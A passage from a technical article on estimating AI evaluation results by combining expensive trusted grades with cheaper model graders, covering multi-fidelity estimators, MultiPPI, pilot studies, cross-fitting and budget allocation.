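Another way past the bound is to assume something about the grader's mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds two error rates into the estimate: how often the cheap grader passes good answers (its true positive rate) and how often it passes bad ones (its false positive rate). If both rates are known, the success rate follows from the cheap scores alone:

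$$p = \frac{\text{share passed} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{true positive rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

If a grader passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, an overall pass rate of 62% implies a success rate of 60%. But if it actually passes 30% of this system's bad answers, the true success rate is 53%, and collecting more cheap scores won't reveal the error. A new model may make subtler mistakes than the models used to measure those rates, and only trusted scores on its answers can show whether the rates still hold.

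## Using several cheap evaluations at once

Each estimate so far has combined one trusted source of scores with one cheap source. An evaluator often has several cheap sources, such as a large grading model whose scores agree fairly closely with those of human experts and a small one that costs almost nothing. Using both can save more than using either alone, but only for certain combinations of cost and correlation.

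### A chain of proxies

Suppose an expert charges \$4 to grade an existing transcript, while a large model can grade it for \$0.40 and a small model for \$0.04. The models' cost ratios relative to the expert are 0.1 and 0.01. Suppose also that the large model's scores correlate with the expert's at 0.9 and the small model's at 0.7. These correlations are optimistic, since automatic graders' scores had a correlation of only about 0.35 with human votes on Chatbot Arena.

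The standard multi-fidelity method nests the samples. The expert grades $n$ transcripts, the large model grades those and more, $m_1$ in all, and the small model grades all of these and more again, $m_2$ in all. Peherstorfer and colleagues write the estimate as a chain of corrections:

$$\hat\mu = \bar h_n + \alpha_1\left(\bar\ell^{(1)}_{m_1} - \bar\ell^{(1)}_{n}\right) + \alpha_2\left(\bar\ell^{(2)}_{m_2} - \bar\ell^{(2)}_{m_1}\right)$$

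Here $\bar\ell^{(1)}$ is an average of the large model's scores and $\bar\ell^{(2)}$ is an average of the small model's. The first bracket corrects the expert's average on $n$ transcripts, just as it does with one proxy. The second corrects the large model's average on $m_1$ transcripts in the same way. Both brackets have an expected value of zero, so the estimate remains unbiased.

The best coefficients are the same as before, $\alpha_i = \rho_i\sigma_{hi}/\sigma_i$. Because the samples are nested, the two corrections are uncorrelated with each other, and the variance is a sum of three terms:

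$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \sigma_{hi}^2\left[\frac{1-\rho_1^2}{n} + \frac{\rho_1^2-\rho_2^2}{m_1} + \frac{\rho_2^2}{m_2}\right]$$

The small model explains 49% of the variance in the expert's scores, and that part averages out over all $m_2$ transcripts. The large model explains a further 32%, which averages out over $m_1$ transcripts. Only the remaining 19% depends on the number of expert grades.

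Minimising this for a fixed budget works as it did for one proxy. With $k$ proxies in order of falling correlation, and $\rho_{k+1}$ set to 0, the best number of runs of proxy $i$ per expensive run is

$$\frac{m_i}{n} = \sqrt{\frac{\rho_i^2-\rho_{i+1}^2}{w_i\,(1-\rho_1^2)}}$$

and the variance ratio is

$$R = \left(\sqrt{1-\rho_1^2} + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sqrt{w_i\left(\rho_i^2-\rho_{i+1}^2\right)}\right)^2$$

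The table applies these formulas to a budget of \$800, enough for 200 expert grades.

| Cheap graders | Expert grades | Large-model grades | Small-model grades | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | – | – | 1.00 |
| small model | 182 | – | 1,785 | 0.61 |
| large model | 121 | 790 | – | 0.52 |
| both | 127 | 522 | 2,044 | 0.47 |

Using the small model as well as the large one lowers the variance ratio from 0.52 to 0.47, which saves about another tenth of the budget. For a pass rate of 30%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points with expert grades alone, 2.3 when the large model is added and 2.2 with both models. Most of the gain comes from the large model. The small model mainly replaces some of the large model's grades, so the evaluator buys 522 grades from the large model instead of 790.

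The formulas assume that the budget covers many expensive runs. *A Multifidelity Monte Carlo Method for Realistic Computational Budgets* (2022) points out that this allocation fails when runs are expensive relative to the budget, because the ideal number of expensive runs can then be less than one.

### When to drop a proxy

The chain works only if each proxy runs on more items than the one before it. From the allocation formula, this requires

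$$\frac{\rho_i^2-\rho_{i+1}^2}{w_i} > \frac{\rho_{i-1}^2-\rho_i^2}{w_{i-1}}$$

where $\rho_0$ and $w_0$ are both 1 and stand for the expensive evaluation itself. The left-hand side is the share of variance that proxy $i$ explains beyond the next proxy, per unit of cost. If a proxy fails this condition, its best number of runs is no larger than the previous proxy's. Its correction is then zero, and the evaluator should drop it.

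In the example, the values rise from 0.19 for the expert to 3.2 for the large model and 49 for the small one, so the chain meets the condition. Suppose we add a medium-sized model with a correlation of 0.75 and a cost ratio of 0.05. It explains only 7 percentage points more of the variance than the small model, which gives it a value of 1.45. Adding it also lowers the large model's value to 2.5, but that is still higher than 1.45. The medium model fails the condition, although it would be a useful proxy on its own.

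Passing the condition doesn't guarantee a saving. For a single proxy, the condition is the same as Ng and Willcox's lenient test, and it has the same weakness in a chain. Suppose the large and small models have correlations of 0.5 and 0.35 with the expert, which is closer to what researchers have measured. Both models pass, but the chain has a variance ratio of 1.03, which is worse than using the expert alone. The small model by itself has a ratio of 0.94.

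Comparing the formula for $R$ with and without the large model gives an exact test. With two proxies, the more expensive one is worth adding to the cheaper one only if

$$\frac{\rho_1^2-\rho_2^2}{1-\rho_1^2} > \frac{4w_1}{(1-w_1)^2}$$

The large model, with a cost ratio of 0.1 and a correlation of 0.9, is worth adding only if the small model's correlation is below about 0.85. The small model is worth adding to the large one if it meets the break-even condition for a single proxy, with $\rho_2/\rho_1$ in place of the correlation and $w_2/w_1$ in place of the cost ratio. Because the small model costs a tenth as much as the large one, its correlation must be at least 0.575 times the large model's, or about 0.52.

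Peherstorfer and colleagues stress that a proxy's contribution depends on which other proxies are in use. If there are only a few candidate proxies, the evaluator can calculate $R$ for every combination that passes the ordering condition and choose the one with the lowest value.

### What a nested chain wastes

These formulas don't include the correlation between the two cheap graders. The chain uses the difference between the small model's averages on $m_1$ and $m_2$ transcripts only to improve the estimate of the large model's average. It never compares the small model's scores directly with the expert's, so if the large model's average is already precise, adding the small model's scores doesn't improve the final estimate.

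This is why the best single proxy limits the whole chain, as Gorodetsky and colleagues proved. If that proxy's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the expert's, each expert grade can be worth at most 5.3 grades used alone, however many other graders the evaluator adds to the chain. But if the two models make largely different mistakes, their scores might correlate with each other at only 0.5. Together they would then explain 89% of the variance in the expert's scores, compared with 81% for the large model alone, and the limit would rise to 9.4.

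The gap can be much larger. One test problem in the same paper is to estimate the average of $x^5$ for a random number $x$ between 0 and 1, using $x^4$, $x^3$, $x^2$ and $x$ as proxies. The best proxy, $x^4$, has a correlation of 0.995 with $x^5$, so a chain can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 100. A weighted sum of all four proxies follows $x^5$ so closely that it could reduce the variance by a factor of about 44,000.

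The paper's alternative, *approximate control variates*, compares every proxy's large-sample average with its average on the items that the expensive system scored:

$$\hat\mu = \bar h_n + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\left(\bar\ell^{(i)}_{m_i} - \bar\ell^{(i)}_{n}\right)$$

One version uses the same runs as the chain, so the evaluator only has to change the calculation. Another gives each proxy its own extra items, so the proxies can run in parallel. The best coefficients in both versions depend on the correlations between proxies. Both versions approach the limit for all the proxies together as the number of proxy runs grows.

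But with a realistic number of cheap runs, this estimate isn't always better than the chain. With the 127, 522 and 2,044 grades in the example, its variance ratio is 0.40 if the two models' scores correlate at 0.5, compared with 0.47 for the chain. If they correlate at 0.78, the small model's scores add no information about the expert's scores beyond what the large model's scores provide. The small model can then only make the large model's average more precise, which the chain does better, and the approximate control variates give a ratio of 0.56. The method helps most when the evaluator can't afford more of the expensive runs but can afford many cheap ones.

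### Multilevel Monte Carlo

Multilevel Monte Carlo, the relative of the method that works with coarser and finer grids, splits the target average into the average of the crudest approximation and a series of differences:

$$\mathbb{E}[h] = \mathbb{E}[\ell^{(2)}] + \mathbb{E}[\ell^{(1)}-\ell^{(2)}] + \mathbb{E}[h-\ell^{(1)}]$$

Engineers estimate each part from a separate random sample. They know how quickly the error, the variance of the differences and the computing time per run change as the grid gets finer, so they can choose the number of levels and the runs on each, and prove that the total error will fall below any chosen tolerance. The guarantee includes the error of the finest grid, because they can always add a finer grid.

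AI evaluations rarely have such a hierarchy. No one knows how quickly a model's scores on individual items approach a larger model's as its size grows. An evaluator can set a token limit to any value, like a grid spacing, but in AISI's tests on hacking tasks, each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by about the same amount, so the differences weren't shrinking. An evaluator also can't add a finer level above a human expert.

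The method can still work without known rates if the evaluator treats the most expensive measurement as the target. *Extensions to Multifidelity Monte Carlo Methods for Simulations of Chaotic Systems* (Oliver, Simmons and Moser, 2021) compares multilevel Monte Carlo with the multi-fidelity chain on this basis. Multilevel Monte Carlo fixes every coefficient at 1 and draws new items for each difference, while the chain fits its coefficients and reuses its items. With one proxy, the chain was always at least as good. With two, it usually but not always had the lower variance. When the correlations were above about 0.8 and each level took a sixteenth as much computation as the one above it, the two variances were generally within about 20% of each other.

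Each run of a chaotic simulation has its own sampling error, independent of the error in any other model's run. This lowers the correlation between models. Luck has a similar effect when two AI systems attempt the same item separately.

### Buying any combination of scores

The chain, approximate control variates and multilevel Monte Carlo each fix in advance which graders score the same items. *Multi-output multilevel best linear unbiased estimators via semidefinite programming* (Croci, Willcox and Wright, 2023) removes this restriction. It considers every possible group of graders and uses an optimiser to calculate how many items each group should score. The resulting estimator has the lowest variance of any unbiased weighted sum of scores that the budget allows, as *Asymptotic Analysis of Multilevel Best Linear Unbiased Estimators* (2020) also states.

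The table compares the methods' variance ratios for the expert and the two models, assuming all three sets of scores have the same standard deviation. The approximate control variates use the chain's runs, and each of the other methods divides the budget in the best way for its design.

| Correlation between the two models | Nested chain | Approximate control variates | Multilevel | Any combination |
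|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

At a correlation of 0.78, the chain is the best design. At 0.5, the best plan for the \$800 is to have all three graders score about 110 transcripts, the large model score another 659 alone, and the small model score a further 1,210 alone. At 0.9, the small model is useful for a different reason. It shares many of the large model's errors, so subtracting some of the small model's score cancels part of those errors.

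*Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) starts from prediction-powered inference and arrives at the same optimisation problem. It extends PPI++, which uses one cheap grader with one adjustable weight, to any number of graders. The method, MultiPPI, jointly chooses which groups of graders to use, how many items each group should score, and how much weight each score should get.

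Let $I$ be a group of graders, such as "expert and large model", and let $n_I$ be the number of items that this group scores. The group's weights $\lambda_I$ set how much each member's average score on those items counts. The estimate adds up the weighted averages for all the groups:

$$\hat\mu = \sum_I \lambda_I \cdot \bar x_I$$

where $\bar x_I$ lists the average score that each grader in the group gave to the group's items. The estimate is unbiased if the expert's weights add up to 1 across all the groups and every other grader's weights add up to 0. In the plan above, the large model has a weight of −0.62 on the 110 shared transcripts and +0.62 on the 659 that it grades alone. Any constant bias in its scores therefore cancels.

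The variance depends on the covariances between the graders' scores, which form a matrix $\Sigma$. If $\Sigma_I$ is the part of the matrix for group $I$, the standard deviation of the group's weighted score on a single item is $s_I = \sqrt{\lambda_I^\top\Sigma_I\lambda_I}$, and the variance of the estimate is the sum of $s_I^2/n_I$ over the groups. If scoring one item with group $I$ costs $c_I$, the best allocation for given weights is

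$$n_I = \frac{B}{\sqrt{c_I}}\cdot\frac{s_I}{\sum_J \sqrt{c_J}\,s_J}$$

This gives more items to groups whose weighted scores are noisy or cheap. Substituting it into the variance leaves a problem in the weights alone:

$$\min_{\lambda}\ \sum_I \sqrt{c_I}\,\sqrt{\lambda_I^\top\Sigma_I\lambda_I} \quad\text{with the expert's weights adding up to 1 and the others' to 0}$$

The variance of the final estimate is the square of this minimum, divided by $B$. The problem is convex, so any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall. It is a second-order cone program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly. The software sets many of the weights to zero, and the evaluator collects no scores from those groups. Finally, the evaluator calculates each $n_I$ and rounds it down.

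A group's cost can differ from the sum of its members' costs. For example, if two graders read the same new transcript, the evaluator generates it only once. The method can also handle several limits at once, such as a fixed number of expert labels and a separate computing budget. The problem then becomes a semidefinite program, a broader type of convex problem that Croci and colleagues also use for engineering models.

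The number of possible groups doubles with each additional grader, so 20 graders can form more than a million. Cowen-Breen and colleagues also tried a restricted version that considers only these groups: all the graders together with the trusted label, all the graders without it, and each grader alone. Its results were very close to the full version's. In engineering, Croci and colleagues report that limiting groups to at most five models loses little accuracy.

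### What minimax optimality means

Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that MultiPPI is *minimax optimal* if the covariance matrix is known. This means that no estimator within the budget, including biased and nonlinear ones, has a smaller worst-case mean squared error. The worst case is the largest error an estimator can have under any distribution of scores with the given covariances.

Another estimator can do better in particular cases. For example, an estimator that always reports 30% has no error if the true pass rate is 30%, but a large error if it is 80%. MultiPPI's mean squared error is the same for every distribution with the same covariances. The proof uses normally distributed scores and an evaluator with almost no prior information about their averages. The best estimate in that case is a weighted sum of the scores, and its error matches MultiPPI's.

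The result also assumes a fixed list of scores. The paper notes that adding nonlinear functions of the scores to the list can generally reduce the variance further. For example, if an expert passes nearly all the answers that a model rates above 80 out of 100 and few of the others, a pass/fail score with a cutoff at 80 may predict the expert's verdict better than the rating itself. In practice the evaluator also has to estimate the covariance matrix, and the minimax guarantee doesn't cover errors in that estimate.

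### Three experiments with AI graders

Cowen-Breen and colleagues tested MultiPPI on three datasets. Each test started with 250 examples that had both a trusted label and a score from every cheap grader. There was a separate budget for cheap scores on other examples, up to the price of 2,000 queries to the most expensive grader. They repeated each test 500,000 times on random samples from the dataset. They compared MultiPPI with using the trusted labels alone, PPI++ with one cheap grader, and a version of PPI++ that always runs all the cheap graders together.

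The first test estimated how often people on Chatbot Arena preferred Claude 2.1 to an early version of GPT-4 Turbo. The trusted labels were human votes. The cheap graders were Gemini 2.5 Pro without extended thinking (\$1.25) and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash (\$0.30). Pro's correlation with the human votes was no higher than Flash's, so paying four times as much for Pro alone was never worthwhile. Flash alone was the best of the simpler methods on small budgets, but using both together was better on large ones.

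Two equally good graders can be more useful than one if they make different mistakes. Suppose each grader's scores have a correlation of 0.35 with human votes and 0.6 with the other grader's scores. With unlimited free scores, using one grader would reduce the number of human votes needed by 12%, and using both would reduce it by 15%.

In the second test, the researchers estimated the share of correct solutions among 500 attempts at mathematics problems from ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding errors in reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the solutions, but the researchers interrupted its thinking after 125, 250, 375 or 500 words and made it give a verdict. A run that continues to 500 words also passes the three earlier checkpoints, so it can supply all four verdicts with little more computation than the final verdict alone requires. The verdicts became more accurate with more thinking, and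 most of the improvement came within 500 words.

With small budgets, MultiPPI collected mainly 125-word verdicts. With large budgets, it used something close to the nested chain, where verdicts from shorter thinking improve the estimated average of those from longer thinking. Among the simpler methods, running all four graders together was best only at the largest budgets.

The third test estimated how often biographies of 524 computer scientists, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, were consistent with known facts. Several copies of a cheap model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, each judged the same pair of biography and fact and explained their reasoning. Another copy read their answers and replied "yes", "no" or "uncertain". If it replied "uncertain", the copies could read one another's answers and debate in a second round. A coin toss decided any cases still uncertain. Adding more copies improved accuracy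 more than adding a second round did.

Each trusted label in this test was the majority vote of five judgments by Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking, so the test shows how well a cheap model can replace an expensive one, not how well it can replace human judges.

MultiPPI had a lower mean squared error than all the simpler methods at every budget in all three tests. Its main practical advantage is that the evaluator doesn't need to know in advance which simpler method suits the budget. Its 95% confidence intervals were reliable in the first two tests, but in the third they contained the true value about 94% of the time at large budgets. The budgets didn't include the cost of the 250 trusted labels, so the tests don't show whether an evaluator should have bought fewer labels and more cheap scores.

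### Why the best mix changes with the budget

The fixed number of trusted labels also explains why MultiPPI moved from cheap graders to expensive ones as the budget grew. As in the earlier case where the expensive results already exist, $n$ labels and $N$ additional cheap scores with correlation $\rho$ reduce the variance by a fraction

$$\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}$$

On a small budget, $N$ is much smaller than $n$, so the reduction is roughly proportional to $\rho^2 N$ and the best grader is the one with the highest squared correlation per dollar. Price hardly matters on a large budget, because $N/(n+N)$ is close to 1 for every grader, so the best choice is the grader with the highest correlation.

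The table shows this for 250 labels and two hypothetical graders. The cheap one costs 0.1 units per score and has a correlation of 0.5, and the expensive one costs 1 unit and has a correlation of 0.7.

| Budget for cheap scores | Variance reduction, cheap grader | Variance reduction, expensive grader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 2% |
| 50 | 17% | 8% |
| 200 | 22% | 22% |
| 2,000 | 25% | 44% |

With several graders, the same reasoning applies to groups of them. Cowen-Breen and colleagues prove that on very small budgets, MultiPPI spends everything on the one group whose scores together explain the most variance per dollar. As the budget becomes large, a growing share goes to the group of all the graders, because it explains the most variance.

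This shift wouldn't happen if the evaluator could also buy additional trusted labels from the same budget. In the \$800 example, doubling the budget doubles the number of grades from the expert and from each model, because the best proportions depend only on prices and covariances.

### More thinking and more bias

In the ProcessBench test, longer thinking made the grader more accurate but didn't generally make it less biased. When Cowen-Breen and colleagues estimated the share of correct solutions from the grader's verdicts alone, with thinking limits from 50 to 3,000 words, the bias grew as the limit increased.

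This is possible because a pass/fail grader's bias depends on the balance between its two kinds of mistake. Suppose 250 of 500 solutions are correct. After brief thinking, the grader rejects 75 correct solutions and accepts 75 wrong ones. It is wrong 30% of the time, but its pass rate is exactly right because the mistakes cancel. After longer thinking, it rejects only 10 correct solutions but still accepts 60 wrong ones. It is wrong only 14% of the time, but its pass rate is 10 points too high. It is still a much better proxy than before, because its correlation with the true labels has risen from 0.40 to 0.73.

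The longer thinking would worsen an estimate based on the grader alone but improve one corrected with trusted labels. In the ProcessBench test, even simple PPI corrections removed the bias.

Evaluators would have less reason to combine graders if the graders had no bias. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how to get an accurate score for each item, not just an overall average, from graders whose scores are correct on average for every item and whose errors are independent. Under these assumptions, the evaluator needs only one grader per item, the one with the lowest product of price and variance. For example, a grader that costs \$0.10 per score with a variance of 0.25 is better value than one that costs \$1 with a variance of 0.04, because ten scores from the first grader also cost \$1 and their average has a variance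 of 0.025.

The paper describes having no bias as an idealisation that may hold approximately after calibration. On ProcessBench it would not have held without correction, and averaging repeated verdicts from the same grader would not have removed the bias.

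## Estimating the correlation from a small pilot

The formulas for splitting a budget treat the correlations, variances and costs as known. In practice, an evaluator estimates them from a *pilot*, a first sample of items that every method scores. Each pilot item needs an expensive run, so pilots are usually small. Stanley, Coons and colleagues (2026) write in *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling* that budgets in engineering simulation often allow only 5 to 20 pilot runs.

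### How much a pilot leaves open

Suppose the expensive system and the proxy have both attempted 30 items, and their scores correlate at 0.8. If the scores are roughly normal, a 95% interval for the true correlation is

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(0.8) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{30-3}}\right)$$

or about 0.62 to 0.90. At a cost ratio of 0.05, the best split would save 15% of the budget at the lower end of that range and 60% at the upper end. The table repeats the calculation for other pilot sizes, with a measured correlation of 0.8 each time.

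| Pilot items | 95% interval for the correlation | Saving at w = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 | −3% to 73% |
| 30 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 15% to 60% |
| 100 | 0.72 to 0.86 | 26% to 51% |
| 300 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 32% to 46% |

With only 10 items, the evaluator can't tell whether the proxy is worth using at all.

For pass/fail scores, these intervals are only approximate and can be much too narrow. If both methods pass about half of the items, a correlation of 0.8 means they disagree on 3 of the 30. A 95% interval for that disagreement rate runs from about 3% to 26%, which corresponds to a correlation between 0.49 and 0.93 and a saving between 4% and 67%.

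It is hard to tell from the scores alone how far to trust the normal formula. Stanley and colleagues examined NASA simulations of a sounding rocket, in which neither the final velocity nor the maximum acceleration followed a normal distribution. The formula roughly predicted how correlations from small pilots varied for velocity, but it was far off for acceleration.

### What a wrong plan costs

An evaluator who plans for a correlation of 0.8 buys about six cheap runs for each expensive one. If the true correlation is 0.62, this split saves 11% of the budget, while the best split would save 15%. If the true correlation is 0.90, it saves 58% instead of 60%, so planning with the wrong correlation wastes little money in either case.

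The bigger risk is overstating how precise the evaluation will be. In the earlier \$400 example, the predicted standard error was 2.5 percentage points. If the true correlation were 0.62 but the coefficient were based on a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 3.1 points, barely better than the 3.2 from expensive runs alone.

Errors in the other inputs usually matter less. If a cheap run costs 7% of an expensive one instead of 5%, the saving in that example falls from 39% to 34%. Stanley and colleagues found that, with a single proxy, the pilot estimate of the correlation accounted for an average of 74% of the variation in lost efficiency, and the pilot estimates of the two standard deviations accounted for the rest.

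A small pilot is riskier when there are more proxies. The same researchers simulated one expensive model with three cheaper ones and compared the nested chain with more flexible estimators, including the kind that can collect any combination of scores. The flexible estimators did better with large pilots, but the chain generally had lower variance with fewer than 10 pilot runs. An optimiser that can use every correlation also uses those that arose by chance in the pilot. With very small pilots, the true variance of the flexible estimators could be ten times the variance predicted from the pilot, while the predictions for the chain were far more realistic.

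### Fitting the coefficient to the same scores

Many evaluators calculate the coefficient from the same trusted scores that go into the final estimate. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, worked out exactly what this does to PPI++ when cheap scores are free and unlimited. One effect is a small bias, because the coefficient and the sample average now depend on the same luck. For a pass/fail proxy with a pass rate of $q$, their formula simplifies to

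$$\text{bias} = \frac{\alpha\,(2q-1)}{n}$$

where $\alpha$ is the best coefficient and $n$ the number of trusted scores. In the example of the two models, $\alpha$ is 0.46 and $q$ is 0.41, so 200 expensive runs give a bias of −0.04 percentage points. With 20 runs it would be −0.4 points, still tiny beside a standard error of about 9 points.

The noise in the fitted coefficient does more harm. For normally distributed scores, the variance of the estimate divided by that of the trusted scores alone is

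$$1 + \frac{1-(n-2)\rho^2}{n-1}$$

A cheap grader improves the estimate only if its correlation with the trusted scores exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of trusted scores. With 20 trusted scores the threshold is 0.24, and a grader below it makes the estimate worse even though its scores cost nothing.

The usual standard error leaves out this loss because its formula assumes that the evaluator chose the fitted coefficient beforehand. Mani and colleagues prove that the resulting variance estimate is always lower than the one for the trusted scores alone, so the interval gets narrower even when the true error has grown. On a protein dataset where the predictions correlated with the labels at 0.81, nominal 95% intervals from 20 labels contained the true value only 87% of the time.

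Adding more cheap scores increases the bias while narrowing the interval. With $n$ labels and $N$ additional cheap scores, the bias is proportional to $N/(n+N)$, so it rises towards a limit as $N$ grows. Cowen-Breen and colleagues use this to explain why the coverage of MultiPPI's 95% intervals was about one percentage point too low at large budgets when it had only 250 labels. The shortfall didn't appear when the number of labels grew in proportion to the budget. With only 10 labels, all the methods they tested had coverage far below 95%, although MultiPPI had the lowest mean squared error.

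### Sample splitting and cross-fitting

The simplest remedy for the bias is to fit the coefficient on a separate pilot, but the pilot's expensive scores then don't contribute to the average.

*Cross-fitting* uses every score. The evaluator divides the trusted scores into two halves, fits a coefficient on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two estimates. This removes the bias exactly, but each coefficient is noisier because it is fitted on half as much data. For normal scores, the minimum useful correlation rises to $1/\sqrt{n/2-2}$, or 0.35 with 20 trusted scores. GPT-4's preferences had about the same correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena.

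On the protein data, the cross-fitted intervals were as reliable as those from the trusted scores alone, but fitting and estimating on the same labels tended to give a lower mean squared error. Cross-fitting is therefore more useful for reporting a trustworthy interval than for getting a good point estimate.

It becomes essential when the evaluator trains the cheap grader itself on the trusted scores. *Design-Based Inference with AI Predictions* (2026) describes the extreme case, a grader that reproduces every label in its training data. Its measured errors are all zero, so the correction disappears, however badly the grader does on new answers. The cross-fitted version divides the labels into $K$ groups and trains one grader without each group. In *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), the estimate is

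$$\hat\mu = \bar h_n + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bar\ell_N^{(j)} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\sum_{i\in I_j}\ell_i^{(j)}\right)$$

where $I_j$ is group $j$ and $\ell^{(j)}$ are the scores from the grader trained without it. Each labelled answer gets its score from a grader that never saw its label.

Cross-fitting might have helped Luo and colleagues, who set aside 50 of their 200 tests of the four-legged robot to train a correction. They could have used all 200 tests both to train the correction and to compute the estimate. If the correlation had stayed at 0.62, the variance would have fallen by about a quarter instead of 6%.

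### Choosing among many proxies

Picking the proxy with the highest pilot correlation exaggerates the expected gain. Suppose ten proxies all have a true correlation of 0.5 with the expensive system. In a pilot of 30 items, the highest of the ten estimated correlations will typically be about 0.69 if their sampling errors are independent. The exaggeration is somewhat smaller in practice, because all ten estimates use the same expensive scores and so their errors are correlated.

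At a cost ratio of 0.05, a correlation of 0.69 implies a saving of 23%. The true saving would be about 2% with the best coefficient, and using the pilot's coefficient would result in a small loss. The evaluator can avoid this by choosing the proxy on one half of the pilot and measuring its correlation on the other half. Fixing the pilot's size beforehand also matters, because stopping as soon as the correlation looks high exaggerates it in the same way.

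### Shrinking noisy estimates

*Shrinkage* moves a noisy estimate towards a safer value. The Ledoit–Wolf method does this for a whole covariance matrix by averaging it with a simple matrix in which all the variances are equal and all the covariances are zero:

$$\hat\Sigma_{\text{shrunk}} = (1-s)\,\hat\Sigma + s\,\bar v\,I$$

Here $\bar v$ is the average variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. The method estimates the weight $s$ from the data. If two graders have equal variances and a measured correlation of 0.8, a weight of 0.1 lowers the correlation to 0.72. In a test with 50 labels, Cowen-Breen and colleagues found that MultiPPI worked better with this matrix than with the raw one at every budget.

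Stanley and colleagues developed a method for a single proxy expected to correlate positively with the expensive model. It calculates an interval for the true correlation, then chooses among many S-shaped curves that convert a measured correlation into an adjusted one. It picks the curve with the smallest expected loss of efficiency under the least favourable correlation in the interval. In simulations with normal scores, this worked better than using the raw correlation, whatever the true correlation was, for pilots of up to at least 15 runs. On the rocket data, with pilots of five runs, it lowered the mean squared error by about 8% on average across 16 outputs. For the final velocity, the proxy reduced the variance on average only with the adjustment.

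Shrinkage also limits the error added by fitting many coefficients. In Liu and colleagues' study of human evaluation, fitting a separate coefficient for each score group raised the error on the preference data by 3–9%. Sharing one coefficient across the groups and penalising large values kept the increase to 0.5% or less.

### A bound on the damage

Cowen-Breen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an inaccurate covariance matrix can harm MultiPPI. If $\hat\Sigma$ is the matrix that the evaluator uses and $\Sigma$ the true one, then

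$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat\mu-\mu_{hi})^2\right] \le V_B + \frac{4\,\sigma^2_{\text{classical}}}{\gamma_{\min}}\,\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert_F$$

as long as $\lVert\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\rVert_F$ is at most $\gamma_{\min}/2$. $V_B$ is the mean squared error with the true matrix, and $\sigma^2_{\text{classical}}$ is the error from spending the budget on trusted scores alone. The norm is the square root of the summed squared errors in the matrix entries. The smallest eigenvalue, $\gamma_{\min}$, is close to zero when one grader's scores are nearly a weighted sum of the others'.

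The extra error grows at most in proportion to the error in the matrix. The possible extra error is greater when some graders are nearly redundant. The theorem treats $\hat\Sigma$ as fixed, so it doesn't cover the bias from reusing the pilot's scores.

The bound is too loose for choosing a pilot size. Suppose an expert and a cheap grader each pass half of the answers, with a correlation of 0.8 and a cost ratio of 0.05. The smallest eigenvalue is 0.25 × (1 − 0.8), or 0.05. Even if the variances are exact, the bound guarantees an improvement over the expert alone only if the estimated correlation is within about 0.014 of the true one. A standard error that small would require about 1,900 pilot items. The actual penalty is usually far smaller, as the calculations for a wrong split show.

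### Paying for the pilot

The evaluator must subtract the pilot's cost from the budget before dividing the rest. In the \$400 example, each pilot item costs \$2.10, so 30 of them cost \$63. If the evaluator then discards those scores, the overall saving falls from 39% to 28%. A pilot of 100 items would cost \$210, and the remaining \$190 would give a less precise estimate than spending the whole \$400 on expensive runs.

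Keeping the pilot's scores in the final average avoids this loss. *Multifidelity Monte Carlo Estimator for High-Dimensional Quantities of Interest* (2026) allows this without extra computation but notes that it biases the estimate, because the pilot also determined the coefficients. If the pilot also determines the number of later runs, its share of the final average depends on its results.

One compromise is to combine the pilot's plain average with the later two-level estimate, using weights chosen beforehand. Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would save about 35% in the \$400 example. The combined estimate is unbiased because the later estimate is unbiased whatever the pilot showed.

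Even a well-designed pilot may not improve the estimate enough to justify the samples it uses. Liu and colleagues found that pilot-based allocation helped with 17 of 19 question-answering systems, but in only one of eight cases on the preference data.

### When the budget buys only a few expensive runs

On a very small budget, the ideal number of expensive runs can be less than one. Rounding down to zero biases the estimate, because it no longer includes any expensive measurements, while rounding up to one can exceed the budget.

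*A Multifidelity Monte Carlo Method for Realistic Computational Budgets* solves this problem one model at a time. If the formula gives less than one expensive run, the analyst buys one, subtracts its cost from the budget and divides the remaining money among the cheaper models with the same kind of formula. If the next model's number is also below one, the analyst buys one run of that model and repeats the calculation. The paper proves that one is the best whole number of runs each time this rule applies. The analyst can safely round the remaining numbers down.

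One test used a formula for the load on a short column, plus two formulas that needed less computation and correlated with it at 0.9999 and 0.9986. The compute budget equaled two runs of the main formula, but simply rounding the run counts would have used the equivalent of 3.15. The modified method ran the main formula once, the middle one once and the one needing the least computation ten times. Its mean squared error was about a fifth of that from running only the main formula, twice.

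Such small samples work only with correlations this high. With a correlation of 0.8 and a 50% pass rate, a single expensive run leaves a standard error of at least 30 percentage points, no matter how many cheap runs are added. A single expensive run also gives no information about the correlation.

AI evaluators are more likely to have a budget for perhaps ten expensive runs. At a correlation of 0.8 and a cost ratio of 0.05, the ideal split is 7.7 expensive runs and 45.9 cheap ones. Rounding down to 7 and 45 leaves 7.5% of the budget unspent and raises the variance by 8%. Using 8 and 40 spends the whole budget and comes within 1% of the ideal variance, so it is worth comparing a few nearby combinations.

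### Intervals for small samples and extreme scores

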